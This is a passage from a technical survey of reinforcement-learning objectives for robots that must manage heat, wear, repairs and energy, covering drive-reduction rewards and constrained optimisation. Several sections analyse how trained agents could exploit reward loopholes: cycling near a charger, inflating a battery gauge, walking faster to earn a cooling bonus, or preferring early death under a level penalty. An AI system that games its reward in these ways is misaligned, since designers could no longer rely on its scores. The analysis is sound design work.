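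In simulation, with motors starting at 30 °C, the combined policy climbed stairs and slopes about as well as the walking policy alone. When the motors started at 58 °C, they overheated in about 70 per cent of trials with the walking policy alone and in fewer than 10 per cent with the combined policy. This was partly because the robot avoided the climb by turning away from its planned path, which it did in about 70 per cent of the hot trials on stairs and 45 per cent of those on slopes.

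Outdoors, an A1 with a 3 kg payload attempted a 650-metre route with grass, cobblestones, slopes and stairs. The walking policy overheated a knee motor after about 5 minutes, before the robot was halfway. The combined policy finished in about 13 minutes and kept the hottest motor below 50 °C, so the corrections help before the motors get hot. However, the real robot never reached the temperatures at which the simulated one left its path.

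### Rewarding the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues avoid the slow signal by rewarding the policy for lower steady temperatures. These depend on the gait and the surroundings, not on the motors' current temperatures, and they respond to a change in torque within a single stride. For one lump, the steady temperature is T∞, given by the formula above. For the network, the steady temperatures are the solution of 13 linear equations, which the simulator can compute in microseconds at every training step. The inputs are squared torques and joint speeds, averaged over about a second to smooth out variation within the stride.

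Because one hot motor is enough to stop the robot, the penalty has to concentrate on the hottest. The group rescales each predicted temperature so that 40 °C becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, then combines the twelve values x₁ to x₁₂:

penalty = ((x₁²⁰ + x₂²⁰ + … + x₁₂²⁰) ÷ 12)^(1/20)

Suppose one gait heats all twelve motors to 60 °C, while another keeps eleven at 40 °C but heats the last to 80 °C, close to the point where the robot shuts down. A simple average would give penalties of 0.50 and 0.08, which favours the second gait. The formula above gives 0.50 and 0.88, which favours the first. Penalising the temperature spread between motors would not work either, because the policy could reduce the spread by heating the cooler motors.

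In the thermal model, faster movement through the air cools the motors, so a policy could have lowered its penalty by walking faster than commanded. To prevent this, the group used the commanded speed in the reward calculation.

At the end of the 174-minute run, the hottest motor was 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. Part of the gain came from lower power consumption. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps and no payload, the robot walked for 193 minutes, compared with 111 minutes under the ordinary policy. Both times, the room was slightly warmer than in the ordinary policy's run, which makes the comparison conservative.

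It is less clear how much of this required a thermal model. In simulation, with 5 kg on board and air at 30 °C, the ordinary policy's hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C. A simple penalty on squared torque, set as high as possible while still letting the policy learn to walk on all terrains, brought that down to 80 °C. The thermal reward brought it down to 72 °C. The torque penalty therefore achieved most of the thermal reward's reduction, but the group did not test it on the real robot. It would probably have left little margin against overheating there, because the thermal policy's gait ran 4.6 degrees hotter on the real robot than in simulation. The thermal reward also increased the robot's error in following speed commands on stairs by 18 to 19 per cent, and the torque penalty had a similar effect.

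Some heat problems have an even simpler remedy. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) found that a Go2 with wheels for feet overheated at the hips because its legs gradually slid apart as it rolled. They trained the robot to lift its feet periodically, which reset the hips, and it completed a route of about 2.8 km without overheating.

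Ségas and colleagues' policy never observes temperature, so it cannot work the motors harder when they are cold or rest them when they are hot. An agent that has to decide when to rest needs temperature in its internal state. The agent can also learn directly from temperature if it makes decisions slowly enough. If a policy chooses once a minute, an extra 10 watts makes the motor more than a degree hotter by the next decision, and 100 decisions cover several times the motor's 26-minute warming time.

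### Fatigue and sliding wear

A motor recovers from heat when it rests, but not from wear. Wear also builds up much more slowly than heat, so the weak training signal is a more severe problem here.

Fatigue is damage from repeated loading. If a part survives N load cycles at a certain stress, each cycle uses up 1/N of its life. Miner's rule adds up these fractions over all the stress levels that the part has experienced:

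D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles at the first stress level and N₁ is the number the part would survive at that level alone. The part should fail when D reaches 1. For example, if a bracket survives 1,000 hard landings or 100,000 ordinary steps, then 200 hard landings and 30,000 steps use up 0.2 + 0.3, or half its life. The rule does not account for the order of the loads.

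Basquin's law gives the number of load cycles a part survives as N = a × (stress)^(−b), where a and b depend on the material. If b is 5, halving the stress makes the part last 32 times as long. An agent can therefore extend a part's life far more by avoiding a few heavy blows than by working slightly less.

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, used these laws to train a robot arm to handle plastic tools gently. The arm either pushed a 2 kg cylinder across a carpet or pressed a door handle and pulled the door open. After each simulated attempt, finite element analysis divided the tool into small elements and computed the stress in each over time. A counting procedure then sorted the irregular stress record into cycles, and Miner's rule gave D, the fraction of each element's life that the attempt had used up. The tool's remaining life, counted in further attempts, is 1/D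 − 1 for the most damaged element, so an attempt that uses up a thousandth of that element's life leaves 999 more.

The arm received a reward for remaining tool life only if it completed the task, because otherwise it could earn the reward by never using the tool. The expected life of a given tool was not known in advance, so the program scaled the reward to the range of tool lives in recent successful attempts. It also passed a share of this final reward back to earlier actions. Like the reward for steady temperatures, this method scores a behaviour's long-term effect on the body before that effect occurs.

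In simulated pushing, four differently shaped tools lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as under a policy trained only on the task. Minimising the torque at the end of the arm was a less reliable substitute and worked poorly for one tool. A light push against a thin section can cause more stress than a firm push against a thick one.

The group could compute stress only in simulation, but it tested the finished policies with real tools, using each tool until it broke or had clearly outlasted the others. It cut small notches into the tools to speed up failure and repeated each combination three times. The table gives the average number of completed tasks.

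| Task and tool | Trained on the task only | Trained to spare the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, first tool | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, second tool | 281 | over 900 |
| Door, first tool | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Door, second tool | 522 | 824 |

The new policies made the tools last longer in every case, but the simulator predicted the size of the gain poorly. For the second tool on the door task, it predicted a life 6.49 times as long, but the real tool lasted only 1.57 times as long. Such errors are likely under Basquin's law, because with an exponent of 5, a 20 per cent error in stress changes the predicted life by a factor of about 2.5. Estimates of this kind can be used to rank ways of using a tool, but they are too uncertain for scheduling its replacement.

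Sliding wear follows a different rule. Archard's law gives the volume of material that rubs off a surface as:

V = k × F × s

F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s is the distance they slide and k is a coefficient that depends on the materials. For steel on steel, k is roughly 10⁻¹³ cubic metres per newton metre, so a pin with a radius of 4 mm that turns under a load of 10 newtons loses about 25 cubic millimetres in a million turns.

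*Durability-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization of the Jansen Linkage* (Wang, 2026) applies the law to the joints of a walking leg driven by a single rotating crank. The crank's bearing turns a full circle at every step but accounts for only 14 per cent of the wear. Most of the wear occurs at pins that swing through small angles while carrying the robot's weight. Wang reduced the computed wear by 56 per cent by changing the lengths of the links. The calculation assumes ideal joints without play, and Wang did not build the leg.

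The coefficient k is hard to know, but it cancels out when a designer compares two gaits on the same joints, so a simulator can rank gaits by wear without it. Predicting when a joint will fail does require k. Because wear depends on the product of force and distance, a gait that reduces heat may not reduce wear. Qian and colleagues' policy used less torque but took quicker steps, and they did not measure whether its joints slid further per metre travelled.

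### Aiming for a given lifespan

A robot on a mission of known length doesn't need to last beyond the mission's end. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (Jha, Weber and colleagues, 2019) simulates an electric motor whose shaft wears faster the faster it turns. At every step, a program predicts the shaft's remaining life by assuming that the present control input continues until the shaft fails. The reward penalises the square of the difference between this prediction and the time left in the mission, so it falls if the shaft is predicted to last too long as well as if it is predicted to fail too early.

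At full voltage, the simulated shaft reached its failure level after 3.4 seconds. The learned controller extended this to about 9 seconds, the target, by using the motor more gently. The example is tiny, and its reward includes no term for useful work, so it doesn't show how much work would be lost. The idea still suits a robot with a fixed mission, because it gives the agent a reason to wear out its body at the right pace.

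### Parts that weaken

Real actuators often lose strength gradually, but in a wear model that only counts use, a part works perfectly until it breaks. A designer can represent gradual loss with a health variable, the fraction of a part's strength or service life that remains, from 1 for a new part to 0 for a failed one.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give every joint such a variable and multiply the policy's command by it:

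executed action = health × commanded action

A joint with a health value of 0.6 carries out 60 per cent of the policy's command. The policy cannot observe the true health values, so a second network estimates them from the last ten observations and actions, in effect by comparing each joint's commands with its movements, and passes the estimates to the policy.

They tested this on four simulated robots. On flat ground, the two-legged robot Cassie scored 14.89 with an ordinary policy, 16.86 with one trained on weakened joints without health estimates, and 52.14 with one that had the estimates. Training on weakened joints therefore helped little unless the policy also had estimates of which joints were weak. When the group replaced the separate estimates with a single number for overall health, performance fell to 82 per cent of the full method's. The gains were uneven. A robot arm's success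 rate at stacking cubes rose from 12.2 to only 27.4 per cent, and for Cassie the ordinary policy did at least as well as the full method in about 16 per cent of the damage patterns.

All of these results come from simulation. On the legged robots Go2 and Cassie, the policy chooses a target position for each joint, and poor health moves that target closer to a default pose. A joint with zero health therefore holds its default position at full strength, whereas a real joint without power would go limp. Limiting the torque to the health value times the motor's rated torque would be more realistic. A weak joint could then still move a light limb normally but would give way under load.

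In most of the trials, health also stays the same throughout an episode whatever the robot does, so the agent can learn to cope with damage but not to prevent it. Wu and colleagues' arm learns to prevent damage to a tool, but it cannot learn to cope with damage because the tool's behaviour never changes as it weakens. To create a need, a simulator has to make loads and sliding lower the health variable at each step, and make the lower value limit what the joint can do next. Because real wear takes months, episodes should start at many different levels of health, just as the thermal studies started theirs with hot motors.

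### When a repair pays

Once parts can wear, the agent can have an action that restores them. Suppose a part is good, worn or failed. At each step, a good part becomes worn with probability 0.1 and a worn part fails with probability 0.2. The robot produces 1 unit per step with a good or worn part. Repairing a worn part takes one idle step and subtracts 5 units from the robot's total output. Dealing with a failed part also takes one idle step but subtracts F units, including any damage from the failure.

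A part stays good for 10 steps on average (1 ÷ 0.1) and then worn for 5 (1 ÷ 0.2). A robot that repairs the part as soon as it is worn has an average cycle of 11 steps, in which it produces 10 units and pays 5:

(10 − 5) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.45 units per step

A robot that waits for the part to fail produces 15 units in a cycle of 16 steps and pays F:

(15 − F) ÷ 16 units per step

Early repair and waiting yield the same when the failure penalty F is about 7.7. When F is 6, waiting is better, at 0.56 units per step, because early repair gives up five productive steps to save 1 unit. When F is 10, waiting yields only 0.31 units per step, so early repair is better.

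Lost time can matter as much as damage. If replacing a failed part takes seven idle steps, perhaps because a technician has to travel, early repair breaks even at F = 5, where the emergency replacement costs no more than the planned one.

Discounting, by contrast, makes early repair less attractive, because repair reduces reward now and increases it later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, early repair is worthwhile only when F exceeds 8.0, and with 0.9 the threshold is 10.8. An agent that neglects its maintenance may therefore be behaving optimally for the discount factor it was given. Designers can also use this small problem to check a training set-up before adding a full robot, because the correct answer is known.

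The calculation assumes that the robot can tell a worn part from a good one. If it can't, it can judge wear only by the time since the last repair. That is a poor guide in this example, because even after long service a part that still works has only about an even chance of being worn. With F at 10, such a robot does best by waiting for the part to fail, which earns 0.31 units per step. A sensor that detects wear would therefore add 0.14 units per step.

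### Spare parts and machines that take in material

The 5 units deducted for a repair stand for a part, a trip to fetch it and the work of fitting it. A simulator can model these separately. It then needs a count of the spares in each place, a rule that allows repair only where there is a spare, and values for the time and energy the journey takes. The policy's observations have to include the stock, or the agent may walk to an empty store.

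A limited stock of parts changes the best time to repair. In the example above, a part gives 10 steps of work on average if the robot replaces it when worn, and 15 if the robot runs it to failure. With ten parts and no resupply, replacing worn parts yields about 100 units in total, while running them to failure yields about 150, less any damage the failures do. However, a failure can strand the robot, for example when a dead leg motor stops it from walking to the parts store. F then includes everything the robot would have produced in the rest of the episode, so it should fetch the spare while it can still move.

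Loose parts also create loopholes. Each part has to keep its health value when the robot removes it, or the agent could restore a worn motor by taking it out and putting it back. A designer can test for such loopholes by running a trained agent in a world with no source of new parts and checking that neither the number of parts nor their total health ever rises.

Some machines already take in parts physically. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots from Truss Links, magnetic bars that join into flat shapes and three-dimensional frames. According to Tech Briefs' *Robots That Eat Robots*, a pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra link, used it as a walking stick and moved downhill over 66 per cent faster. An earlier version of the study, *Robot Metabolism* (2024), also describes structures that regained their shape after an impact knocked them apart, and a robot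 that helped a flat arrangement of links fold into a pyramid.

In every physical experiment, a person at a keyboard sent commands to the links or started pre-programmed movements, so the machines did not decide what to take in. The experiments show that a robot's body can grow and recover using parts it finds, but they do not show whether an agent could learn when this is worth doing.

To train such an agent, a simulator would need a body that can change size. Most policies have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so the designer would have to reserve some for links the robot doesn't yet have or give each link its own controller. Every added link also increases weight and power consumption, so growing isn't always an improvement. The robots take in finished, working links rather than raw material, so in a simulator a link is much like any other spare part that someone has to make.

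## Writing the objective: penalties, limits, survival and drive reduction

A simulator with a battery, motor heat and wear determines what an agent can do, while the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase, determines what it should aim for. A designer can penalize energy use, limit harm to the body, reward survival, or compute the reward from the agent's internal state. Each choice lets the agent score well in some way the designer didn't want, and most of these failures are predictable from the formulas.

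### A price on energy

The simplest objective subtracts a price for energy from the task reward:

reward = task reward − λ × energy used

If the energy penalty λ is too high, the agent does best by staying still, much as Wan and colleagues' robot stood still under a thermal penalty. Suppose a loaded Go2 earns 1 point per metre and loses λ points per joule. It uses 142 watts walking at 0.96 metres per second, but only 44 watts lying down with its motors idle. Walking scores 0.96 − 142λ points per second and lying still scores −44λ, so lying still is better once λ exceeds about 0.0098.

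In practice the agent can get stuck lying still at much lower values of λ, because walking earns more reward than lying still only after the agent has learned to do it well. A clumsy early gait that draws 250 watts and moves at 0.1 metres per second scores worse than lying still at any λ above about 0.0005. With λ at 0.005, a good gait would be the best policy, but training might never find it. One remedy is to start with a low λ and raise it once the robot can walk.

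### A limit on average cost

Finding a good λ by trial and error is slow, and the right value changes whenever the task reward does. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit instead. The agent has to

maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, while keeping the expected sum of γᵗcₜ at or below d.

Here rₜ is the task reward at step t, and cₜ is a separate cost, for example 1 if any motor is above 80 °C and 0 otherwise. The budget d is the most cost the designer will accept.

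A common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price that the training program adjusts automatically. The program trains the policy for a while on the reward r − λc, measures the resulting cost, and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The constant η sets the size of each adjustment to the multiplier, which rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below. If every parcel becomes worth ten times as much, the multiplier settles at ten times its old value and the best policy stays the same. If no policy can meet the budget, however, the multiplier keeps rising until the task reward hardly matters, and the robot may stand still.

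The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit allows overheating in 1 per cent of steps. A policy meets it if the motors stay cool in 99 runs and overheat throughout the hundredth, although a real robot would shut down in that last run. A robot that averages 140 watts can also trip its protective electronics with a burst of 1,000 watts.

Discounting the cost makes this worse. With γ at 0.99, overheating that occurs 1,000 steps into a run counts only about 0.00004 times as much as the same overheating at the start. A limit on the average cost per step avoids this.

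A budget of zero would in theory rule out even a single violation, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. But training only approaches this limit, and the agent violates it in the process. For damage that the robot can't survive even once, the designer needs a rule that checks every action, such as a strictly enforced control barrier function. A limit on average cost is better suited to quantities such as daily energy use or monthly wear, where the total matters more than any single moment.

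### A reward for staying alive

Another option is to give the agent 1 point for every step until it dies. If it dies after T steps, its discounted total is:

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) ÷ (1 − γ)

When the objective is survival, the designer doesn't have to choose penalty weights or set points, and the agent has to discover which internal variables matter. Yoshida (2018) used a reward derived from theory to train agents to survive. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables.

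Staying idle is often the safest behavior, so a parcel robot with this reward would stay parked on its charger. The objective also hardly distinguishes a long life from an endless one when γ is low. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step survived, the highest possible total is 100, and a robot that dies after 500 steps already gets 99.3.

The reward is also a poor training signal, because it stays the same at every step until the agent dies. The loaded Go2 takes about 522,000 steps to empty its battery, so training would have to connect the robot's death with choices it made hundreds of thousands of steps earlier.

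### The drive function

The drive gives a much earlier signal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define it as:

D = (|x₁|ⁿ + |x₂|ⁿ + … + |x_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here x₁ to x_N are the distances of the N internal variables from their set points, and the modeller chooses the exponents n and m. The reward for a step is the fall in drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

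With n = m = 2, the drive is the Euclidean distance from the set point. Suppose a robot has an energy deficit of 3 and a heat excess of 4. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A full recharge leaves only the heat excess, so the drive falls to 4 and the robot earns a reward of 1. If its motors had been at their set-point temperature, the same recharge would have lowered the drive from 3 to 0, and the robot would have earned 3.

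The result depends on the units. If the designer measures charge as a fraction and temperature in degrees, a robot with 80 per cent of its charge missing and motors 20 degrees too hot has a drive of about 20.02. A full recharge then earns a reward of less than 0.02. Dividing each deviation by the largest the robot can tolerate puts the needs on a common scale.

The formula also treats deviations in both directions alike, so a cold motor would count as a need. For a variable such as heat, the designer can count only the excess. For charge, a penalty for excess is useful if the robot should leave the charger early, but the set point must then be below 100 per cent, because the battery cannot charge beyond full.

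Keramati and Gutkin choose the exponents to reproduce several patterns in animal behaviour. A larger portion of food should be worth more, and the same portion should be worth more to a hungrier animal. In experiments where each successive reward takes more work, rats keep working longer when the portions are larger or when they are hungrier. An unrelated need should make food less attractive, much as calcium deficiency reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. The animal should also avoid risk by choosing a guaranteed portion over a gamble with the same average.

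These properties depend on the exponents and, as stated, hold only below the set point. The table shows which properties hold for some common choices.

| Drive | Worth more when the need is greater; risk-averse | Worth less when another need is unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances (n = 1, m = 1) | No | No |
| Euclidean distance (n = 2, m = 2) | Only if another need is unmet | Yes |
| Squared distance (n = 2, m = 1) | Yes | No |
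| n = 4, m = 2 | Yes | Yes |

With a single need, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes the drive x², where x is the deficit. Reducing the deficit from 5 to 4 gives a reward of 9, but reducing it from 1 to 0 gives only 1. At a deficit of 5, a certain gain of 2 gives a reward of 16, while an even chance of gaining 4 or nothing gives 12 on average. With Euclidean distance, each unit of deficit removed gives a reward of 1, so the robot is indifferent between the certain gain and the gamble.

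Published versions of the formula give different conditions on the exponents, so anyone implementing it should check them. The 2014 paper requires n > m > 1, but Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), require m > n > 2 for the same formula. The 2014 condition is correct. With n = 3 and m = 6, which the 2011 condition allows, a single need with deficit x gives a drive of √x. Reducing the deficit from 5 to 4 then gives a reward of 0.24, while reducing it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of 1, so food would be least rewarding to the hungriest animal. The 2014 paper also appears to make an error in giving n = m = 1 as the Euclidean case. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues use m for the inner exponent and r for the root, but state the condition as m > n > 1.

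Keramati and Gutkin also tested risk aversion in a simulation where an agent chose between two compartments with the same average supply of food. It learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. However, the agent started at its set point, where a deviation in either direction is penalized, so even a plain sum of distances would probably have made it risk-averse.

It's unclear whether animals have a drive function of this form. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the theory to animals' appetite for salt, leaves open how to observe the function. A robot's designer doesn't have to settle this, but must decide whether one need should suppress another. If the robot above had a heat excess of 40 instead of 4, a full recharge would earn a reward of only 0.11. That is sensible if the heat is about to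 destroy the motors, but less so if the battery is also about to run out.

### Penalising drive or rewarding its fall

A designer can penalize the drive itself at every step, so that the reward is −Dₜ₊₁, instead of rewarding the fall in drive. A robot that stays at a drive of 5 receives a reward of −5 per step under this level penalty, but 0 under drive reduction.

Over an endless life, however, they favour the same behaviour. The discounted total under drive reduction is:

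(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives:

total = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its initial drive D₀, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are therefore the same objective, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central result.

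Their proof assumes that every path ends at the set point, which suits an animal that eats until it is full but not a robot whose battery keeps draining. The identity still holds for an agent that runs forever if the drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to continuous time and to a body that drifts from its set points even when the agent does nothing.

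Splitting the reward for a single step shows what drive reduction adds to a level penalty:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The first bracket is an example of potential-based shaping, an extra reward that gives the agent earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues described it in 1999, and Yoshida and colleagues, in their review, credit work from 2024 with connecting it to homeostatic reward. Over an endless life, the shaping terms add up to D₀ whatever the agent does, so only the second term, a small penalty on the level of drive, distinguishes one policy from another.

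Because the feedback comes early, an agent with this reward can learn that a need is dangerous without dying. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and had not yet learned anything about the value of their actions. Each action moved the internal state by one unit, and every step away from the set point brought a punishment. None of the agents strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 trials. This protection depends on the small steps, so a robot that can fall down a staircase in one action gets no such warning.

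The small penalty also determines how the agent balances maintaining its body against doing its work. Suppose the parcel robot receives a reward of 1 per parcel in addition to the fall in drive. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for staying at a drive of 5 is 0.05 per step, so the robot will stay there permanently if that yields more than one extra parcel every 20 steps. With γ at 0.999, the threshold drops to one extra parcel every 200 steps. Raising γ to make the robot plan further ahead therefore also makes it neglect its body, unless the designer increases the weight on drive reduction to compensate.

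At γ = 1 the penalty disappears, and the total reward depends only on the drive at the start and at the end. A robot could then let its battery run almost flat for hours without reducing its total reward, as long as it recharged by the end. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy. This follows only if reward is drive reduction, because with an undiscounted penalty on the level of drive, staying near the set point would still earn a higher total.

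### Loopholes in drive reduction

The identity holds only if the reward covers every change in the internal state. A designer can easily break this condition by rewarding the robot when it charges but forgetting to subtract reward when the battery drains. The robot can then collect points by repeatedly driving in circles next to the charger to use up energy and recharging. With the full reward, the robot loses 3 points as the deficit grows from 0 to 3 and regains at most 3 by recharging. Because the regained points come later and are discounted, the cycle produces a net loss. The simulator should compute the drive before and after the whole step, including the battery drain.

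Designers may add a bonus for charging to help an agent discover the charger, but the bonus also weakens the agent's incentive to stop when it has enough. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a constant T to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion raises the internal variable by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T ÷ 2K. If a robot charges 2 percentage points at a time and should stop at 80 per cent, a bonus of 40 per portion raises its effective set point by 10 points, so it continues to 90.

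The reading of the internal state must also be correct. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by its taste, before digestion has any effect, and that they like saccharin because its sweetness makes them overestimate its value. Their equivalence between reward and stability holds only if such estimates are right on average. A robot with a poor battery gauge could learn to raise the reading instead of the charge. In simulation, the designer can avoid this by computing the reward from the true charge, even if the policy observes only the gauge.

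### What death is worth

The two kinds of reward differ most when the agent can die. Under a level penalty, the agent loses reward at every step while alive and none after death, so it can increase its total reward by dying early. A penalty on energy use has the same flaw if a fall ends the episode and the agent usually loses reward by continuing.

Drive reduction treats death differently. If the agent dies on reaching a drive of D_T after T steps, its total is:

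D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)D_T

The last term equals what the agent would lose by staying at D_T forever. A constant drive of D_T from step T onward has a discounted sum of γ^(T−1)D_T ÷ (1 − γ), and the penalty multiplies this sum by 1 − γ, leaving γ^(T−1)D_T.

Consider a robot that has a drive of 5 and dies if its drive reaches 10. It can walk 40 steps to a charger, during which its drive stays at 5, and then lower its drive by one unit per step. Its other options are to do nothing and stay at 5 forever, or to let its drive rise by one unit per step until it dies. The table gives the discounted total for each option, with γ = 0.99.

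| Course of action | 1 point per step alive | Penalty on the level of drive | Drive reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the charger and recover | 100 | −172 | 3.3 |
| Stay at a drive of 5 | 100 | −500 | 0 |
| Deteriorate and die after five steps | 4.9 | −39 | −4.9 |

The survival reward scores recovery and permanent discomfort the same. The level penalty favours death even though the robot could reach the charger. Only drive reduction ranks recovery, permanent discomfort and death as a designer would want.

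Drive reduction can still favour self-destruction when the robot's drive is low. Suppose a robot has just left its charger with a drive of 0, and its drive will average about 2 for the rest of its life. If it keeps working, its total reward is about −2. If it destroys itself by falling down a staircase while its battery is full and its motors are cool, its last drive is 0 and its total reward is 0, so the fall scores higher. Ending the episode with an off switch would likewise count as staying at the current drive forever.

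The designer can fix this by assigning death a drive at least as high as any the robot can experience alive. Death then counts as staying in the worst possible state, so surviving can never score worse than dying. Alternatively, the designer can include structural damage among the internal variables, so that a fatal fall directly raises the drive.

The original rule is more reasonable for a robot with an empty battery, because the robot stays where it is with its needs unmet until a technician arrives. If someone usually fetches it within two hours, the simulator can model the breakdown as two hours of lost work and continue the episode.

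Laurencon and colleagues train their agent to minimise the discounted level of drive directly. They say this covers the agent's "remaining lifetime", but their formula sums drive over an infinite future. If the sum stopped at death, the agent could lower it by dying.

### Time limits and true death

Most training episodes end at a time limit even if the robot is in good condition. Whether the program treats this cutoff as death affects what the agent learns.

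Many algorithms learn a value estimate V, a prediction of the discounted reward still to come from a given state. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × V(next state)

When the agent dies, it can earn no future reward, so the learning target is the current reward alone. When an episode ends at a time limit, the agent would have continued, so the target should also include the estimated future reward. Leaving this out teaches the agent that ordinary, healthy states sometimes lead to sudden death.

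Treating a time limit as death causes a larger error in the value estimate when γ is higher. Suppose an agent that never dies earns a reward of 1 per step in episodes of 1,000 steps and can't observe the clock. With this mistake, one step in 1,000 appears fatal. When γ is 0.99, the correct value of every state is 100, but the estimate settles at about 91. When γ is 0.999, the correct value is 1,000, but the estimate settles at about 500. Agents whose needs change slowly require a high γ, so the error is largest for them.

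The direction of the error depends on the objective. With a level penalty, the time limit looks like relief from further penalties, while with drive reduction it looks as if the robot's drive will stay at its current level forever. Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for training environments, reports death and time limits through separate signals, "terminated" and "truncated", so a designer can handle them differently.

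### Comparing the definitions in training

Level penalties and drive reduction favor the same behavior when an agent's life never ends, so experiments are needed to find out which works better in practice. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared reward definitions from earlier studies on a simulated body with continuous motor control. The reward based on the difference in drive performed best.

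The identity suggests two possible reasons for this result. Drive reduction gives feedback whenever the body's condition changes, which may speed up learning, and it doesn't reward early death. A designer could separate these effects by also testing a level penalty that, at death, penalizes the agent as if its drive stayed at its last value for ever. If that version did as well as drive reduction, the treatment of death would explain the difference. If it still did worse, the early feedback would be the more likely reason.

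Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, cite the earlier work as evidence that drive reduction has computational advantages, and use it to train a simulated four-legged animal with two nutrient levels. The main part of the reward is 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point, which is 0 for both nutrients. A food item raises one nutrient by 0.1, so eating earns more the further that nutrient is below its set point: 5 points at −0.3 and 1 point at −0.1. If the nutrient is already at 0, eating loses 1 point.

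The squared distance corresponds to n = 2 and m = 1, so the needs don't interact. A shortage of one nutrient doesn't reduce the reward for eating the other, and this agent therefore lacks one of the properties that Keramati and Gutkin wanted from a drive function.

An episode ends in death if either nutrient goes below −1 or above 1. The squared distance from the set point is therefore at least 1 at death, compared with at most 0.06 at the start, so the animal can't avoid its needs by dying while its nutrient levels are still good. In the simplest version of its metabolism, an animal that starts at the set point starves after about 6,700 steps without food, or five and a half minutes. The time limit is 60,000 steps, about nine times as long, so the animal has to eat repeatedly to reach it.

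To make training easier, Yoshida and colleagues combine the homeostatic reward with small penalties for tilting the body and using torque. Unlike shaping, these penalties can change the best policy. If they were much larger, the animal could lose more reward by walking to food than it gained by eating, and the objective would again favour standing still.

### Combining several needs

Adding up plain deviations lets an agent neglect one need as long as it does well on the others. Suppose a robot can either leave both its charge and its motor temperature 3 units from their set points, or keep its motor temperature at the set point and leave its charge 5 units short. The plain sum is 6 for the first option and 5 for the second, so the robot scores better by neglecting its battery. Squaring the deviations before adding them gives 18 and 25, which makes the first option better. Euclidean drive,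 the square root of the squared sum, ranks the options the same way, at 4.2 and 5.

Squared penalties are an example of concave aggregation, in which each further unit of loss in a need lowers the total score more than the one before. Under maximin, the most extreme way to protect the worst-off need, a state is scored by that need alone. An agent scored this way gains nothing by charging its battery if its motors are further from their set point. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that with dozens of objectives, almost any action makes something worse. An agent that compares actions with doing nothing may therefore usually do nothing.

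They propose softer rules that transform each objective and then add the results. One of them, in its simplest form, uses different functions for losses and gains:

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is zero or negative, and ln(1 + x) if x is positive

For the robot above, two losses of 3 give a total of −38, while a single loss of 5 gives −147, so the exponential penalizes neglect far more strongly than squaring does. It is also more sensitive to scale. A loss of 20 gives about −485 million, and one such value could outweigh everything else the agent has learned.

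Smith and colleagues compared their rules in four small grid worlds, where an agent had to complete a task without side effects such as leaving doors open. They repeated each experiment with the task reward or the safety penalty scaled by factors from 0.01 to 100. The agent learned faster with the split function than with an established method that prioritizes reaching a minimum level of safety. None of the tasks involved a body with needs, so the results are only indirect evidence for robots.

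Another of their rules does cover set points, with temperature as an example. It leaves the task reward unchanged and subtracts the square of the deviation from the set point. If a parcel is worth 1 point, the robot will accept a deviation of up to 1 unit to deliver it, but not 2 units, which would lose it 4 points. If the parcel is worth 100 points, the robot will accept up to 10 units. Like any penalty, the squared term discourages large deviations but doesn't rule them out.

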